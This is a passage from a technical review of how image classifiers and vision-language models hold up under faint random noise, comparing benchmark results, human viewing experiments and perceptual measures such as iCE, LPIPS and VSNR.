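These figures leave out wrong answers that noise happens to correct, but such corrections are unlikely to close a gap of almost ten points at 0.03. Adversarial training is therefore a poor choice for faint noise. It overtakes noise training only at much stronger noise, somewhere between 0.08 and 0.10.

Stronger noise training might do better even there. The noise-trained network in this table was trained with noise of at most 8/255 (about 0.031). The WideResNets that Siedel and colleagues trained with noise of 0.07 were 88.3% accurate at noise of 0.106, though the two studies used different networks and training schedules.

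Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at random noise, because adversarial training already provides so much probabilistic robustness. Their results support this if the aim is to keep correct answers correct when noise is added, but they favour noise training if the aim is to get as many correct answers as possible under faint noise.

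The lost accuracy may not be inevitable. KL-PGD, which uses a different measure of harm to search for bad changes, has a clean accuracy of 87.55% with the same survival rate. Yang and colleagues found that networks trained for robustness did much better on their training pictures than on test pictures. For two such training methods, they narrowed this gap with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They attribute the tradeoff to current methods, because the classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust.

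The last column of the first PRBench table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, the strongest attack in the benchmark. The noise-trained network gets every picture wrong under this attack, although 99.12% of its right answers stay right under random noise of the same maximum size. Even after adversarial training, AutoAttack can make the network misclassify about 45% of the pictures it otherwise gets right, while random noise almost never does. Good results under random noise are therefore no evidence that a classifier can resist an attacker.

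### Transformers

The appendix to *PRBench* also covers transformers, which relate all parts of a picture to one another, unlike the convolutional networks in Siedel's experiments. The transformers had been pretrained on other data before Zhang and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-10. The next table shows results for noise of up to 8/255. All values except network size are percentages, and the last two columns are again clean accuracy multiplied by survival.

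| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy, standard training | Survival, standard training | Right with and without noise, standard training | Right with and without noise, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 | 94.85 | 97.64 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 5 | 95.92 | 98.23 | 94.2 | 94.9 |
| DeiT-Small | 22 | 97.28 | 98.91 | 96.2 | 96.1 |
| ViT-Small | 22 | 95.10 | 98.83 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
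| ViT-Base | 86 | 98.30 | 98.92 | 97.2 | 97.6 |
| ViT-Large | 307 | 98.46 | 99.30 | 97.8 | 97.5 |

All five transformers lose fewer right answers than the ResNet-18. ViT-Large loses only 0.7% of its right answers, less than a third as many as the ResNet-18, but it also makes less than a third as many mistakes on clean pictures. Its lost answers equal about 45% of its clean error, close to the 43% for the ResNet-18. A measure that divides by clean error, as iCE does, would therefore show no improvement from the ResNet-18 to ViT-Large.

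Noise training increases survival for every transformer, but it also lowers clean accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 points. The two effects nearly cancel out for most of them, and DeiT-Small and ViT-Large classify slightly fewer images correctly under noise than they do after standard training. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy much more, by 11 to 18 points.

### Counting every changed answer

A classifier's answer can change without its accuracy changing, and neither iCE nor probabilistic robustness counts all such changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich do count them in ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C for subtle changes. It contains short sequences of slightly altered pictures for ten kinds of change, such as noise, rotation and brightness. For noise, each sequence starts with a clean picture, followed by noisy copies of it. The flip probability is the share of noisy copies that get a different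 answer from the clean picture. For a clean picture $x$ and random noise $\delta$, it is

$$\mathrm{FP} = P\left(f(x + \delta) \neq f(x)\right)$$

The calculation does not use the true labels, so any change in the predicted class counts as one flip, whether from right to wrong, from wrong to right or from one wrong class to another. By the standard of human perception, on which iCE is based, this is arguably a better measure than iCE.

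AlexNet changes its answer for 23.65% of the pictures with what Hendrycks and Dietterich call minute Gaussian noise. ResNet-50 changes its answer 59% as often, or for about 14% of them. These rates are far higher than the losses on CIFAR-10, but they count every changed answer, so they do not mean that noise raises the error by 14 points. ResNet-50 gets 23.9% of clean ImageNet pictures wrong, and with 1,000 classes, many of the changes may be from one wrong answer to another. Hendrycks and Dietterich meant the noise to be subtle but did not test whether people could see it.

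A classifier's accuracy on clean images does not reliably predict its stability under noise. SqueezeNet, a compact network, has a slightly lower error on clean images than AlexNet (41.8% compared with 43.5%), but it changes its answer for about 35% of the noisy pictures, nearly 1.5 times as many as AlexNet.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested adversarial logit pairing, a form of adversarial training that trains a model to give similar outputs for a picture and its attacked version. On a version of ImageNet-P made from Tiny ImageNet, it reduced a ResNet-50's average flip probability by 41% across all kinds of change. Other researchers had already found attacks that got past it.

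### Loss of confidence

A network can also become less sure of an answer before it changes it. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measure this with the Brier score, which compares the probabilities a network gives to the $K$ classes with the true answer. For one picture, it is

$$B = \frac{(p_1 - y_1)^2 + \dots + (p_K - y_K)^2}{2}$$

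Here $p_k$ is the probability given to class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The score for a dataset is the average over its pictures, and a perfect network scores 0. If a network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and one wrong class 0.1, it scores 0.01 for that picture. If noise changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the score rises to 0.16, even though the network still ranks the true class first.

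Levene and Harris add Gaussian noise in many separate draws and take the 95th percentile of the scores. They divide it by the score without noise and plot the ratio against the strength of the noise, calling the plot a robustness curve. Unlike iCE, the curve shows the effect of noise at every strength, including the faintest.

Their only image dataset is MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. They tested a simple network on 1,000 of these pictures, scaling the noise to how much each pixel normally varies from picture to picture. On the fitted curve, the Brier score doubles when the noise has a standard deviation of about 15% of that variation.

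They describe the curves with the Gompertz function, an S-shaped formula used for growth, and report very close fits. But for MNIST with noise on all pixels, the fit is poor when the noise is faint. A robustness curve should start at 1, because with no noise the score is divided by itself, but the printed parameters give about 0.63. Later values, which rise to many times the starting value, dominate the measure of fit. The Gompertz formula is therefore unreliable for imperceptible noise, though the measured points could still be useful.

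Dividing by the clean score causes the same problem as it does in iCE. The MNIST network has a clean Brier score of 0.0137, so a small rise doubles it. A network that predicts heart disease has a clean score of 0.1059, which never quite doubles, even with noise as large as the data's normal variation. Part of this contrast comes from the difference in clean scores.

### The studies on one scale

Three of the studies tested standard networks on CIFAR-10 and give enough detail for a direct comparison. The table shows the rise in error as a percentage of the clean error, as in iCE. For PRBench, the "rise" is the percentage of test pictures whose classification changes from right to wrong. The L2 lengths and relative rises for the second and third studies are calculated here from the published figures.

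| Study | Network and training | L2 length of noise | Clean error | Rise in points | Rise relative to clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siedel's 2023 study | DenseNet, standard | 0.50 on average | 5.37% | 0.92 | 17% |
| Siedel and colleagues (2022) | WideResNet, standard | 0.32 | 8.32% | 0.23 | 3% |
| | | 0.64 | 8.32% | 1.01 | 12% |
| | | 0.96 | 8.32% | 2.50 | 30% |
| | WideResNet, noise of 0.03 | 0.96 | 8.69% | −0.17 | −2% |
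| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-18, standard | 1.00 | 5.15% | 2.24 | 43% |
| | ResNet-18, noise of 8/255 | 1.00 | 5.83% | 0.83 | 14% |
| | ResNet-18, adversarial | 1.00 | 16.17% | 0.31 | 2% |

At an L2 length of about 1, the noise lowers the accuracy of the two standard networks by similar amounts, 2.50 and 2.24 points. The relative figures differ more because the WideResNet makes more mistakes on clean images. At a length of 0.5, the WideResNet's results at neighbouring noise strengths suggest a drop of about 0.6 points, compared with 0.92 for the DenseNet. The results agree reasonably well, given that the networks have different designs and were trained for different lengths of time.

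The results for noise-trained networks seem to conflict, with a small gain in one study and a loss of 0.83 points in the other. Much of this gap could come from how the studies count, since Siedel and colleagues subtract corrected answers from lost ones, while Zhang and colleagues count only the lost ones. Neither study reports both numbers, so it is unknown how much of the gap this explains.

All three studies found that training with noise removes most or all of the harm from noise of similar strength. They differ on how much it lowers accuracy on clean images. In the 2023 study, networks trained on a single kind of spread-out noise lost at least 1.4 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. The ResNet-18 in PRBench lost 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, and the WideResNets trained with noise of 0.01 or 0.02 lost nothing measurable. The easier dataset may explain part of the difference, but the 0.01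 noise was also only about half as long as the weakest spread-out noise in the 2023 study. Anyone who wants protection only against imperceptible noise may therefore lose little clean accuracy by training with equally faint noise.

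## Human viewing experiments and the threshold of visibility

"Imperceptible" can mean that people cannot see a change to a picture, or that they may see it but still say the picture shows the same thing. The first meaning allows much less noise than the second. In viewing experiments, people have noticed changes of only 2 to 8 grey levels, but they still recognised most CIFAR-10 pictures after changes of about 28.

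The noise in iCE is clearly imperceptible in the looser sense of the word. It is less certain that nobody can see it, because Siedel and colleagues chose the noise levels by eye.

### Why a p-norm limit is a poor guide

Researchers studying attacks often treat an L-infinity limit of 8/255, or eight grey levels, as the edge of visibility. Siedel and colleagues note this convention but say that an exact threshold is hard to justify. The limit is based more on habit than on measurement. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which used p-norm limits. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the limits match human perception, and the rest gave no reason.

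*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) gives an early estimate of the visibility threshold, based on the researchers looking at their own examples. The threshold was about 15 grey levels for changes spread evenly over the picture, and about 100 for the largest single change in an attack that concentrated its changes on the object.

The background largely determines how visible noise is, an effect that Winkler and Süsstrunk, in *Visibility of Noise in Natural Images*, call masking. Brightness matters too. *GreedyFool* (2020) gives a formula for the smallest visible change in brightness, where $L$ is the highest brightness nearby on the scale from 0 to 255:

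$$T(L) = \begin{cases} 17\left(1 - \sqrt{L/127}\right) + 3 & \text{if } L \le 127 \\ \frac{3}{128}(L - 127) + 3 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold of visibility is a brightness change of 20 levels in black areas, 3 in mid-grey and 6 in white. The L0.5 noise in iCE typically changes one colour value of one pixel in a CIFAR picture by about 20 levels. This changes the pixel's brightness by about 12 levels if the value is green, which a person might notice against mid-grey, but by only about 2 if it is blue.

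Viewing size also matters. On an ordinary desktop screen seen from 60 cm, noise in single pixels forms a pattern of up to about 20 cycles per degree of vision, so fine that the eye responds weakly. Enlarging a CIFAR picture eight times lowers this to about 2.5 cycles per degree, close to where the eye is most sensitive. A person could therefore miss the noise at one size and see it at another, although every p-norm distance stays the same.

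Sen and colleagues tested whether any p-norm could predict what people notice. They used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a change to the image step by step until they could just see a difference, and could go back to the original to check. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks.

In one comparison, the researchers altered 288 red values in the cat picture, either scattered at random or around the eyes. Participants typically noticed the scattered changes only when they reached 62 grey levels, but noticed the changes around the eyes at 37. No p-norm can account for this difference, because the two versions are equally far from the original in every p-norm if each value changes by the same amount. L3 came closest to fitting all the results, but it still left a lot of variation.

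The medians also show how sensitive people can be. Dividing them by the size of the picture gives the typical change to a value:

- An attack on the macaw became noticeable at about 2.0 grey levels.
- An attack on the panda became noticeable at about 4.0 levels.
- A shift of every value in the macaw towards mid-grey became noticeable at about 8.5 levels.

The iCE noise typically changes a value by 1.5 to 2.9 levels in CIFAR pictures and by 1.5 to 5.2 in Tiny ImageNet pictures. These ranges overlap the sizes of change that people noticed, so someone switching between a clean and a noisy picture might see some of the noise. The comparison is rough because attacks can contain patterns that stand out more than random noise.

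### What people notice at the usual limits

Three newer studies used adversarial perturbations to test the conventional limits directly. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether bird photographs had been altered. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a three-choice test on faces, in which guessing is correct 33% of the time. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), viewers sorted 25 altered and 25 clean pictures.

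| Study | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | most altered pictures noticed | over 80% noticed | not tested |
| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack* | 35% correct | 60.8% correct | not tested |
| *Pushing the Frontier* | not tested | 27.4% noticed | 42% noticed |

At 8/255, people noticed more than 80% of the altered pictures in one study and 27.4% in another. Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the gap. Redgrave and Czajka first showed participants examples of altered pictures, and each participant saw five versions of the same ten photographs, which made comparison easier. Yes-or-no answers also depend on how readily people say "altered" when they are unsure. Making people choose between pictures largely avoids this problem.

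Visibility also depends on the type of attack. In a second experiment in *Pushing the Frontier*, ten participants each saw 40 pictures from four attacks, all with a limit of 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. The researchers had told participants that only half the pictures were altered, but all 40 were. The percentages therefore rank the attacks by visibility but are not detection rates.

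Random noise within the same limit is weaker than many attacks, which can move every value by the full amount. None of the three studies tested random noise.

### When people's answers change

Testing the looser meaning of "imperceptible" requires a different experiment, in which people name what they see. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports one with 399 participants. Separate groups saw original pictures, attacked pictures meant to look like the originals, and attacked pictures meant to mislead people as well as the classifier. In each row of the table, both kinds of attack stayed within similar or equal distances of the originals.

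| Pictures and distance | Originals | Meant to look similar | Meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4–5% of pixels changed | 95% correct | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance of 6 | 93% correct | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity distance of 0.1 | 91% correct | 79% | 36% |

An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the length of the L2 noise in iCE and corresponds to a typical change of about 28 grey levels. When a change of this length was meant to look harmless, people still recognised 89% of the pictures, which was not significantly worse than for the originals. When it was meant to mislead them, their accuracy fell to 57%. A p-norm limit therefore predicts neither whether people see a change nor whether it alters their answers, at least at these large distances.

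Two pictures can also look alike when the distance between them is large. Sharif and colleagues cite a slightly rotated image of a dog and a slightly transformed image of a horse, each at an L2 distance of at least 15.83 from its original.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that subtle image changes designed to fool neural networks also influence human choices. Human answers are therefore not a perfectly fixed standard, even for small changes.

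### Measures of image quality

Image-quality measures are meant to predict how different two pictures look to a person. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas. LPIPS compares how a trained network responds to the two pictures. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) collected human ratings and compared fifteen measures with them to find out which work for attacked pictures.

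Some good evidence supports LPIPS. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.94 between an AlexNet version of LPIPS and how often people noticed seven kinds of attack. SSIM did less well in other tests. Sen and colleagues found that its values varied widely among pictures that people could only just tell from the originals. Sharif and colleagues give an example in which two photographs of different animals have an SSIM of 0.89, where 1 means identical, while a photograph and its noisy copy have only 0.77.

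Even a good measure of difference cannot show that a change is invisible without a threshold. For this reason, *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated images, reports LPIPS and SSIM but does not describe its changes as imperceptible, even at 8/255.

*VSNR* (Chandler and Hemami, 2007) does include a threshold. It first estimates how much contrast a distortion needs before people can detect it in a given natural image, and returns infinity if the distortion is below that threshold. A fourth measure, VIF, estimates how much of the original's visual information survives in the copy. A perfect copy scores 1, and a score near 0 means almost all the information is lost.

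### A requirement based on human recognition

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, combined VSNR and VIF into a score for visual change. For an original picture $x$ and an altered one $x'$, it is

$$\Delta_v = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if VSNR} = \infty \text{ or VIF} > 1 \\ 1 - \text{VIF} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A change scores zero if it is invisible according to VSNR or if it improves the picture. Hu and colleagues then measured how high the score could go before people's answers got worse.

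About 2,000 people took part. Each ImageNet picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing in the brain, and the viewer chose "car" or "not car". The researchers tested eight transformations, each with 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures. Five people judged each picture, which gave 80,000 answers. No participant saw two versions of the same picture.

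The researchers grouped the answers by $\Delta_v$, smoothed the results and looked for the point where people did significantly worse. They did this separately for correct answers and for answers that matched those for the original image.

| Transformation | Limit for correct answers | Limit for unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Colour (RGB) change | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
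| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The limit of 0.91 for Gaussian noise allows a VIF as low as 0.09, which means that noise has destroyed about nine tenths of the visual information by this measure. Noise that strong is plainly visible, but people could still tell cars from other things in a fifth of a second.

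The limit does not apply to the small pictures used for iCE. Hu and colleagues also tested people on CIFAR-10, but none of the four transformations they used was noise. The limits for correct answers under frost and JPEG compression fell to 0.61 and 0.60. The researchers say their limits apply only to pictures of the same kind.

They turned the limits into two requirements for a classifier. Correctness-preservation requires the classifier to be at least as accurate on altered pictures within the human limit $t_c$ as on the originals:

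$$\text{accuracy}(\Delta_v \le t_c) \ge \text{accuracy on originals}$$

Prediction-preservation concerns unchanged answers and needs no true labels. The share of answers that match those for the originals must be at least as high for all changes within the limit $t_p$ as for the smallest changes, those with $\Delta_v$ up to a small value $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{agreement}(\Delta_v \le t_p) \ge \text{agreement}(\Delta_v \le \varepsilon)$$

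A requirement like correctness-preservation would mean an iCE score of zero or less. Prediction-preservation is closer to the flip probability, but it can miss the errors under faint noise that iCE is meant to measure. A classifier that changed 5% of its answers under the faintest noise would pass if it also changed 5% under all noise within the limit, because its instability under faint noise would count as the baseline.

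### The ResNet-50 example and the other models

Hu and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise, using 200 batches of 50 pictures. Its accuracy at recognising cars was 99.53% on the originals and 99.08% on the noisy pictures, a gap of 0.0045 with a standard deviation of 0.0061. The gap is smaller than its uncertainty, so it might seem that the network should pass. But the test requires 95% confidence that there is no loss, and the upper end of the plausible range is

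$$0.0045 + 1.645 \times 0.0061 \approx 0.0145$$

This is above zero, so ResNet-50 fails. It also fails prediction-preservation, where the gap is 0.0011 and the standard deviation 0.0045, giving an upper end of about 0.0085.

With this much uncertainty, no network with ResNet-50's accuracy on the originals could pass, because it would have to score 1.0 points higher on the noisy pictures, or 100.5%. Larger batches would reduce the uncertainty, but a network that lost no accuracy would still pass at most about one time in twenty. Allowing a small loss, such as 0.5 points, would make the test workable.

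The standard is easier for people than for the classifier, because uncertainty counts in people's favour instead of against them. The human limit is the noise level at which a drop in performance becomes statistically significant. An experiment with more viewers could detect smaller drops and would probably give a lower human limit.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Under Gaussian noise, the six ImageNet networks lost 0.11 to 0.45 percentage points of accuracy, and ResNet-50 lost the most. Their gaps for unchanged answers ranged from −0.02 to 0.11 points, which Hu and colleagues consider close to passing. The CIFAR-10 networks had larger gaps, up to 8.0 points of accuracy under contrast changes.

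Accuracy and stability did not always go together. Of the six ImageNet networks, a ResNeXt-101 had the highest accuracy under noise but ranked fifth in how often its answers stayed the same.

### People and networks from faint to extreme noise

A follow-up used 14 types of corruption and a harder task, with 16 categories in place of two. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, collected about 70,000 answers on corrupted pictures and 50,000 on originals from 7,718 people, again with 200 milliseconds per picture. Their measure averages performance over the whole range of visual change:

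$$R = \int_0^1 P(\text{success} \mid \Delta_v = v)\, dv$$

"Success" means either a correct answer or the same answer as for the original image. Shen and colleagues also calculate how closely a network matches people. They take the area between the two curves where the human curve is higher, divide it by the whole area under the human curve, and subtract the result from 1, so a network that never does worse than people scores 1.

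For Gaussian noise, none of the 21 networks scored 1 on accuracy, and three scored 1 on unchanged answers. At low noise levels, every network changed its answers less often than people did.

This result does not show that faint noise changes people's answers more often than a network's, although it seems to undermine the idea that people are steady under faint noise and networks are not. Nobody saw both versions of a picture, so the human figure compares different people's answers. It therefore includes disagreements and slips after a very brief look, which would occur even without noise. The comparison also uses 16 broad categories, so a network that switches from one breed of dog to another still counts as consistent.

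Shen and colleagues also found that ImageNet-C has almost no pictures with a $\Delta_v$ below 0.5 for Gaussian noise, so a network's score on that benchmark gives little information about how it handles faint noise.

People's accuracy fell in much the same way under Gaussian, uniform, shot and impulse noise, with no statistically significant differences. The networks also reacted similarly to Gaussian and uniform noise until $\Delta_v$ reached about 0.8. One kind of noise may be enough to test whether people can still recognise the object, but the kind could still affect whether they can see the noise at all.

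### How to test the iCE noise

A direct test would show a person a clean picture and a noisy copy side by side and ask which is noisy. Someone who cannot see the noise will be right half the time. No such test of the iCE noise appears to have been published.

The method is well established. HDR-VDP's *About the data set*, which accompanies a computer model of human vision, describes a four-picture version used to measure when people could detect white noise and other distortions in complex images. Researchers at the Visual Image Processing Laboratory showed people pairs of coloured patches and asked which was noisier, collecting more than 10,000 judgements at four brightness levels and four noise levels.

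A test for iCE would need to cover six kinds of noise at the CIFAR settings and six at the Tiny ImageNet settings. If viewers got 500 of 1,000 independent trials right for one kind, the 95% upper limit on their true success rate would be about 52.6%. After correcting for lucky guesses, this means they would see the noise in at most about 5% of pictures. Twelve such tests would take 12,000 judgements. The researchers would also have to keep the screen, viewing distance and enlargement constant. They could calculate VSNR beforehand to find the pictures in which the noise is most likely to be visible.

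Rounding to whole grey levels would erase some of the noise before anyone saw it, so the classifier should receive the same rounded pictures as the viewers.

Even a limit of 5% might not be strict enough. Faint noise raised the error of the standard CIFAR-10 network by only 0.92 percentage points, so the new mistakes could all fall on the few pictures where people can see the noise. This is plausible because Han and colleagues found that the pictures most vulnerable to noise tend to have neutral colours, and people may notice noise more easily against mid-grey. The most informative pictures to show people would therefore be those the classifier gets right without the noise and wrong with it.

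## Larger models, medical images and ordinary photographs

Nobody appears to have published iCE scores for current large models, so we do not know whether they share the weakness that Siedel and colleagues measured in small networks. The nearest evidence comes from three 2026 studies that added similarly faint noise to pictures given to vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words. Two found little or no loss of accuracy, and the third found that about half of the answers changed. Classifiers can also label ordinary photographs differently when they look much alike, but movement, camera processing and file handling cause most of the differences between those photographs.

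### Faint noise in vision-language models

The epsilons in iCE do not apply to larger pictures, because most p-norm distances grow with the number of values. The typical change to a value, which is between 1.5 and 5.2 grey levels for the iCE noise, is easier to compare across picture sizes.

The weakest Gaussian noise in *VLM-RobustBench* has a standard deviation of 5.1 grey levels. *VTC-AUDIT* (Li, 2026) used noise of 2 and 5 levels, and *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) used 1 to 16.

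| Study | Models | Noise in grey levels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VLM-RobustBench* | nine, with 4 to 30 billion parameters | 5.1 | accuracy 0.1–0.2 points higher |
| Li | three, with 8 to 9 billion | 2 and 5, averaged with six other changes | scores 0.02–0.65 points lower |
| Wani and colleagues | one, with 2 billion | 1 to 16 | about 50% of answers changed |

*VLM-RobustBench* obtained this result on 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a general test of visual understanding. The nine models answered 88.2% of them correctly on average. Without the pictures, their accuracy fell by 46.7 percentage points, so most of their success depended on the pictures. On a second test, MMMU-Pro, removing the pictures lowered accuracy by only 11.9 points, so a steady score on that test would be weak evidence about the models' vision.

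A gain of 0.1 points is about one question in 869 and could easily be chance. At their lowest strength, all the corruptions on average changed 1.8% of the MMBench answers from right to wrong and 1.1% from wrong to right. If faint noise changes about as many answers, the standard error for one model is roughly 0.6 points. An iCE of 17%, like that of the standard CIFAR-10 network, would mean a loss of about 2.0 points, which would probably have shown up in an average over nine models. A loss of a few tenths of a point could have gone unnoticed.

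Li took 500 pictures from each of four question sets, which cover charts, text in pictures, everyday scenes and whether an object is present. Li changed each picture in eight ways, applying noise, JPEG compression, blur and darkening at two strengths each. The largest drop in score was from 82.89% to 82.24%, for Qwen3.5-9B. These scores combine all eight changes, so they don't isolate the effect of noise. If the other six changes had no net effect, noise alone could have lowered that model's score by 2.6 points. Li inspected 100 examples per question set and found that people could still answer nearly all of them, but did not test whether anyone could see the changes.

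Wani and colleagues got a very different result when they added noise to 400 pictures and gave them to Qwen3-VL-2B. About half of the model's answers changed, whether the noise affected only coarse patterns, only fine detail, or both. Shifting pictures sideways or up and down changed only 6.2% of its answers.

The 50% figure also cannot hold for the models in *VLM-RobustBench*. Only about 12% of their answers on clean images were wrong, so noise could have corrected no more than that. If half of all their answers had changed, accuracy would have fallen by at least 26 points. A smaller model on a different test might be less stable, but a gap this wide needs an explanation, and the paper gives none. The program may have prepared the clean and noisy pictures differently for the model. Running the experiment with zero noise would check this, since no answers should then change.

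Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in how well a model supports its answers. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models with 19 corruptions at five strengths. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers less reliable. For example, a wrong answer could become right with only weak support. Because they deliberately picked 849 questions on which three small models gave varying answers as the corruption got stronger, their results show that such changes happen, but not how common they are in ordinary use.

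### Discarding part of the picture

Faint noise seems to have a larger effect when a program discards part of the picture to save computing time. A vision-language model turns a picture into hundreds or thousands of visual tokens, each a list of numbers that describes a small area. Li tested two methods that reduce the number of tokens to a quarter. One of them, DivPrune, picks tokens one at a time, always choosing the one that differs most from those already picked, so a slight change to the picture can alter an early choice and therefore many later ones.

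Li looked at cases in which the full model was right on both the clean and the altered picture, and the reduced model was right on the clean one. With DivPrune, the three reduced models failed on 5.7% to 14.2% of these altered pictures. When Li made them keep the tokens chosen from the clean picture, they failed on only 2.1% to 4.6%. Weaker changes, including noise of 2 grey levels, caused nearly as many failures as stronger ones.

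Li also reports this comparison for noise alone. The effect was largest on InternVL3.5-8B's answers to questions about charts. Under noise of 2 or 5 levels, the model failed 23 percentage points more often with newly chosen tokens than with those from the clean picture.

This does not mean that noise lowered its accuracy by 23 points. DivPrune alone cuts the model's score on clean charts from 78.0% to 29.8%, so many of the remaining right answers may depend on a lucky choice of tokens. Any new choice could then fail, whether or not noise caused the change. Li acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of altering the picture from the effect of replacing a successful choice. The comparison also leaves out cases where the new tokens correct a wrong answer.

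The number of changed tokens was a poor predictor of which answers would fail. The reduced model's uncertainty on the clean picture was a better one. When a failing case was compared with one that did not fail, uncertainty was higher for the failing case 70% to 84% of the time, depending on the model and method. This again fits the geometric account of noise near a decision boundary.

### ImageNet models under stronger noise

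The broadest recent test on ImageNet appears to have used much stronger noise than iCE. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) tested 1,174 pretrained models on ImageNet pictures with added Gaussian noise. The transformers they compare in detail lost between 9 and 48 percentage points of accuracy. Losses that large suggest the noise was plainly visible, so the results don't show how the models would handle the noise in iCE.

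These results suggest which design choices are worth testing with faint noise. Kim and colleagues compared versions of the same transformer for pictures 224 and 384 pixels wide. In every pair, the version for larger pictures lost more accuracy, so more pixels do not automatically protect a model against noise. For example, one small model's accuracy fell from 75.5% to 40.3% at the lower resolution and from 78.4% to 30.5% at the higher one.

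Kim and colleagues also conclude that transformers are more robust if they divide the picture into larger patches. This conclusion depends on their measure of robustness, which is how many places a model rises or falls in a ranking of all 1,174 models when they add noise. One model with 32-pixel patches rose 327 places, while its counterpart with 16-pixel patches rose 65. But the model with larger patches lost more accuracy, 15.4 points compared with 13.3, and was less accurate both with and without noise. It had more room to rise because it started much lower in the ranking.

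The same problem affects their comparison with CLIP models, which learn by matching pictures to captions. Four CLIP transformers fell in the ranking, while four transformers of the same size trained on labelled pictures rose. But the two groups' losses overlap. The CLIP models lost 14.9 to 18.2 percentage points, and the others lost 10.6 to 20.9.

An experiment on CLIP's preprocessing provides better evidence. Before a picture enters the network, CLIP subtracts an average from each colour value and divides the result by about 0.27, whereas many other transformers divide by 0.5. Kim and colleagues gave six CLIP models the other transformers' settings and then trained them to recognise breeds of cats and dogs. Accuracy on noisy test pictures was 6.5 to 21.6 points higher than with the original settings, while accuracy on clean pictures stayed about the same or improved.

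Kim and colleagues explain this by the division by a smaller number, which makes the noise almost twice as large when it reaches the network. But the division also increases the picture's own contrast by the same factor, so the argument gives only a looser upper limit on the network's reaction. The experiment is more convincing than the theory and would be easy to repeat with faint noise.

*Beyond False Stability* (2026), a paper about defences against attacks, also tests a large CLIP transformer on clean pictures with increasing amounts of uniform and Gaussian noise. Accuracy, averaged over eight datasets with finely divided classes, fell only gradually as the noise grew. This is compatible with a small loss at the faintest strengths.

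Hendrycks and Dietterich found in 2019 that slight noise changed ResNet-50's prediction for about 14% of ImageNet pictures. No comparable figure seems to exist for current models. Researchers could obtain one easily, because many pretrained models are free to download and the test needs no training. To calculate iCE as well, they would have to choose new noise strengths for the larger pictures and check that people cannot see the noise.

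### Medical images

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, applied the measure behind PRBench to PathMNIST, a collection of 107,180 tissue images from studies of bowel cancer, divided into nine classes. They trained a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 on 89,996 of the images and kept 7,180 for testing. The ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of the clean test images correctly.

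They then tested both networks with defocus blur, motion blur, pixelation, and changes to staining, colour saturation and brightness. The table gives some of the probabilistic robustness scores in percent.

| Corruption | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.20 | 40.74 |
| Defocus blur | 66.03 | 72.32 |
| Brightness raised | 62.84 | 67.91 |
| Brightness lowered | 76.83 | 77.03 |
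| Saturation | 77.03 | 76.89 |

Both networks were also relatively robust to pixelation and changes in staining. ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but was not clearly better under every corruption.

None of these corruptions adds random noise to individual pixels, so the study is not evidence about the weakness that iCE measures. Zhang and colleagues also do not say how strong the corruptions were. Without a test on pathologists, we cannot tell whether a score of 40% under motion blur means that the networks are fragile or that the blur removed the detail needed to recognise the tissue.

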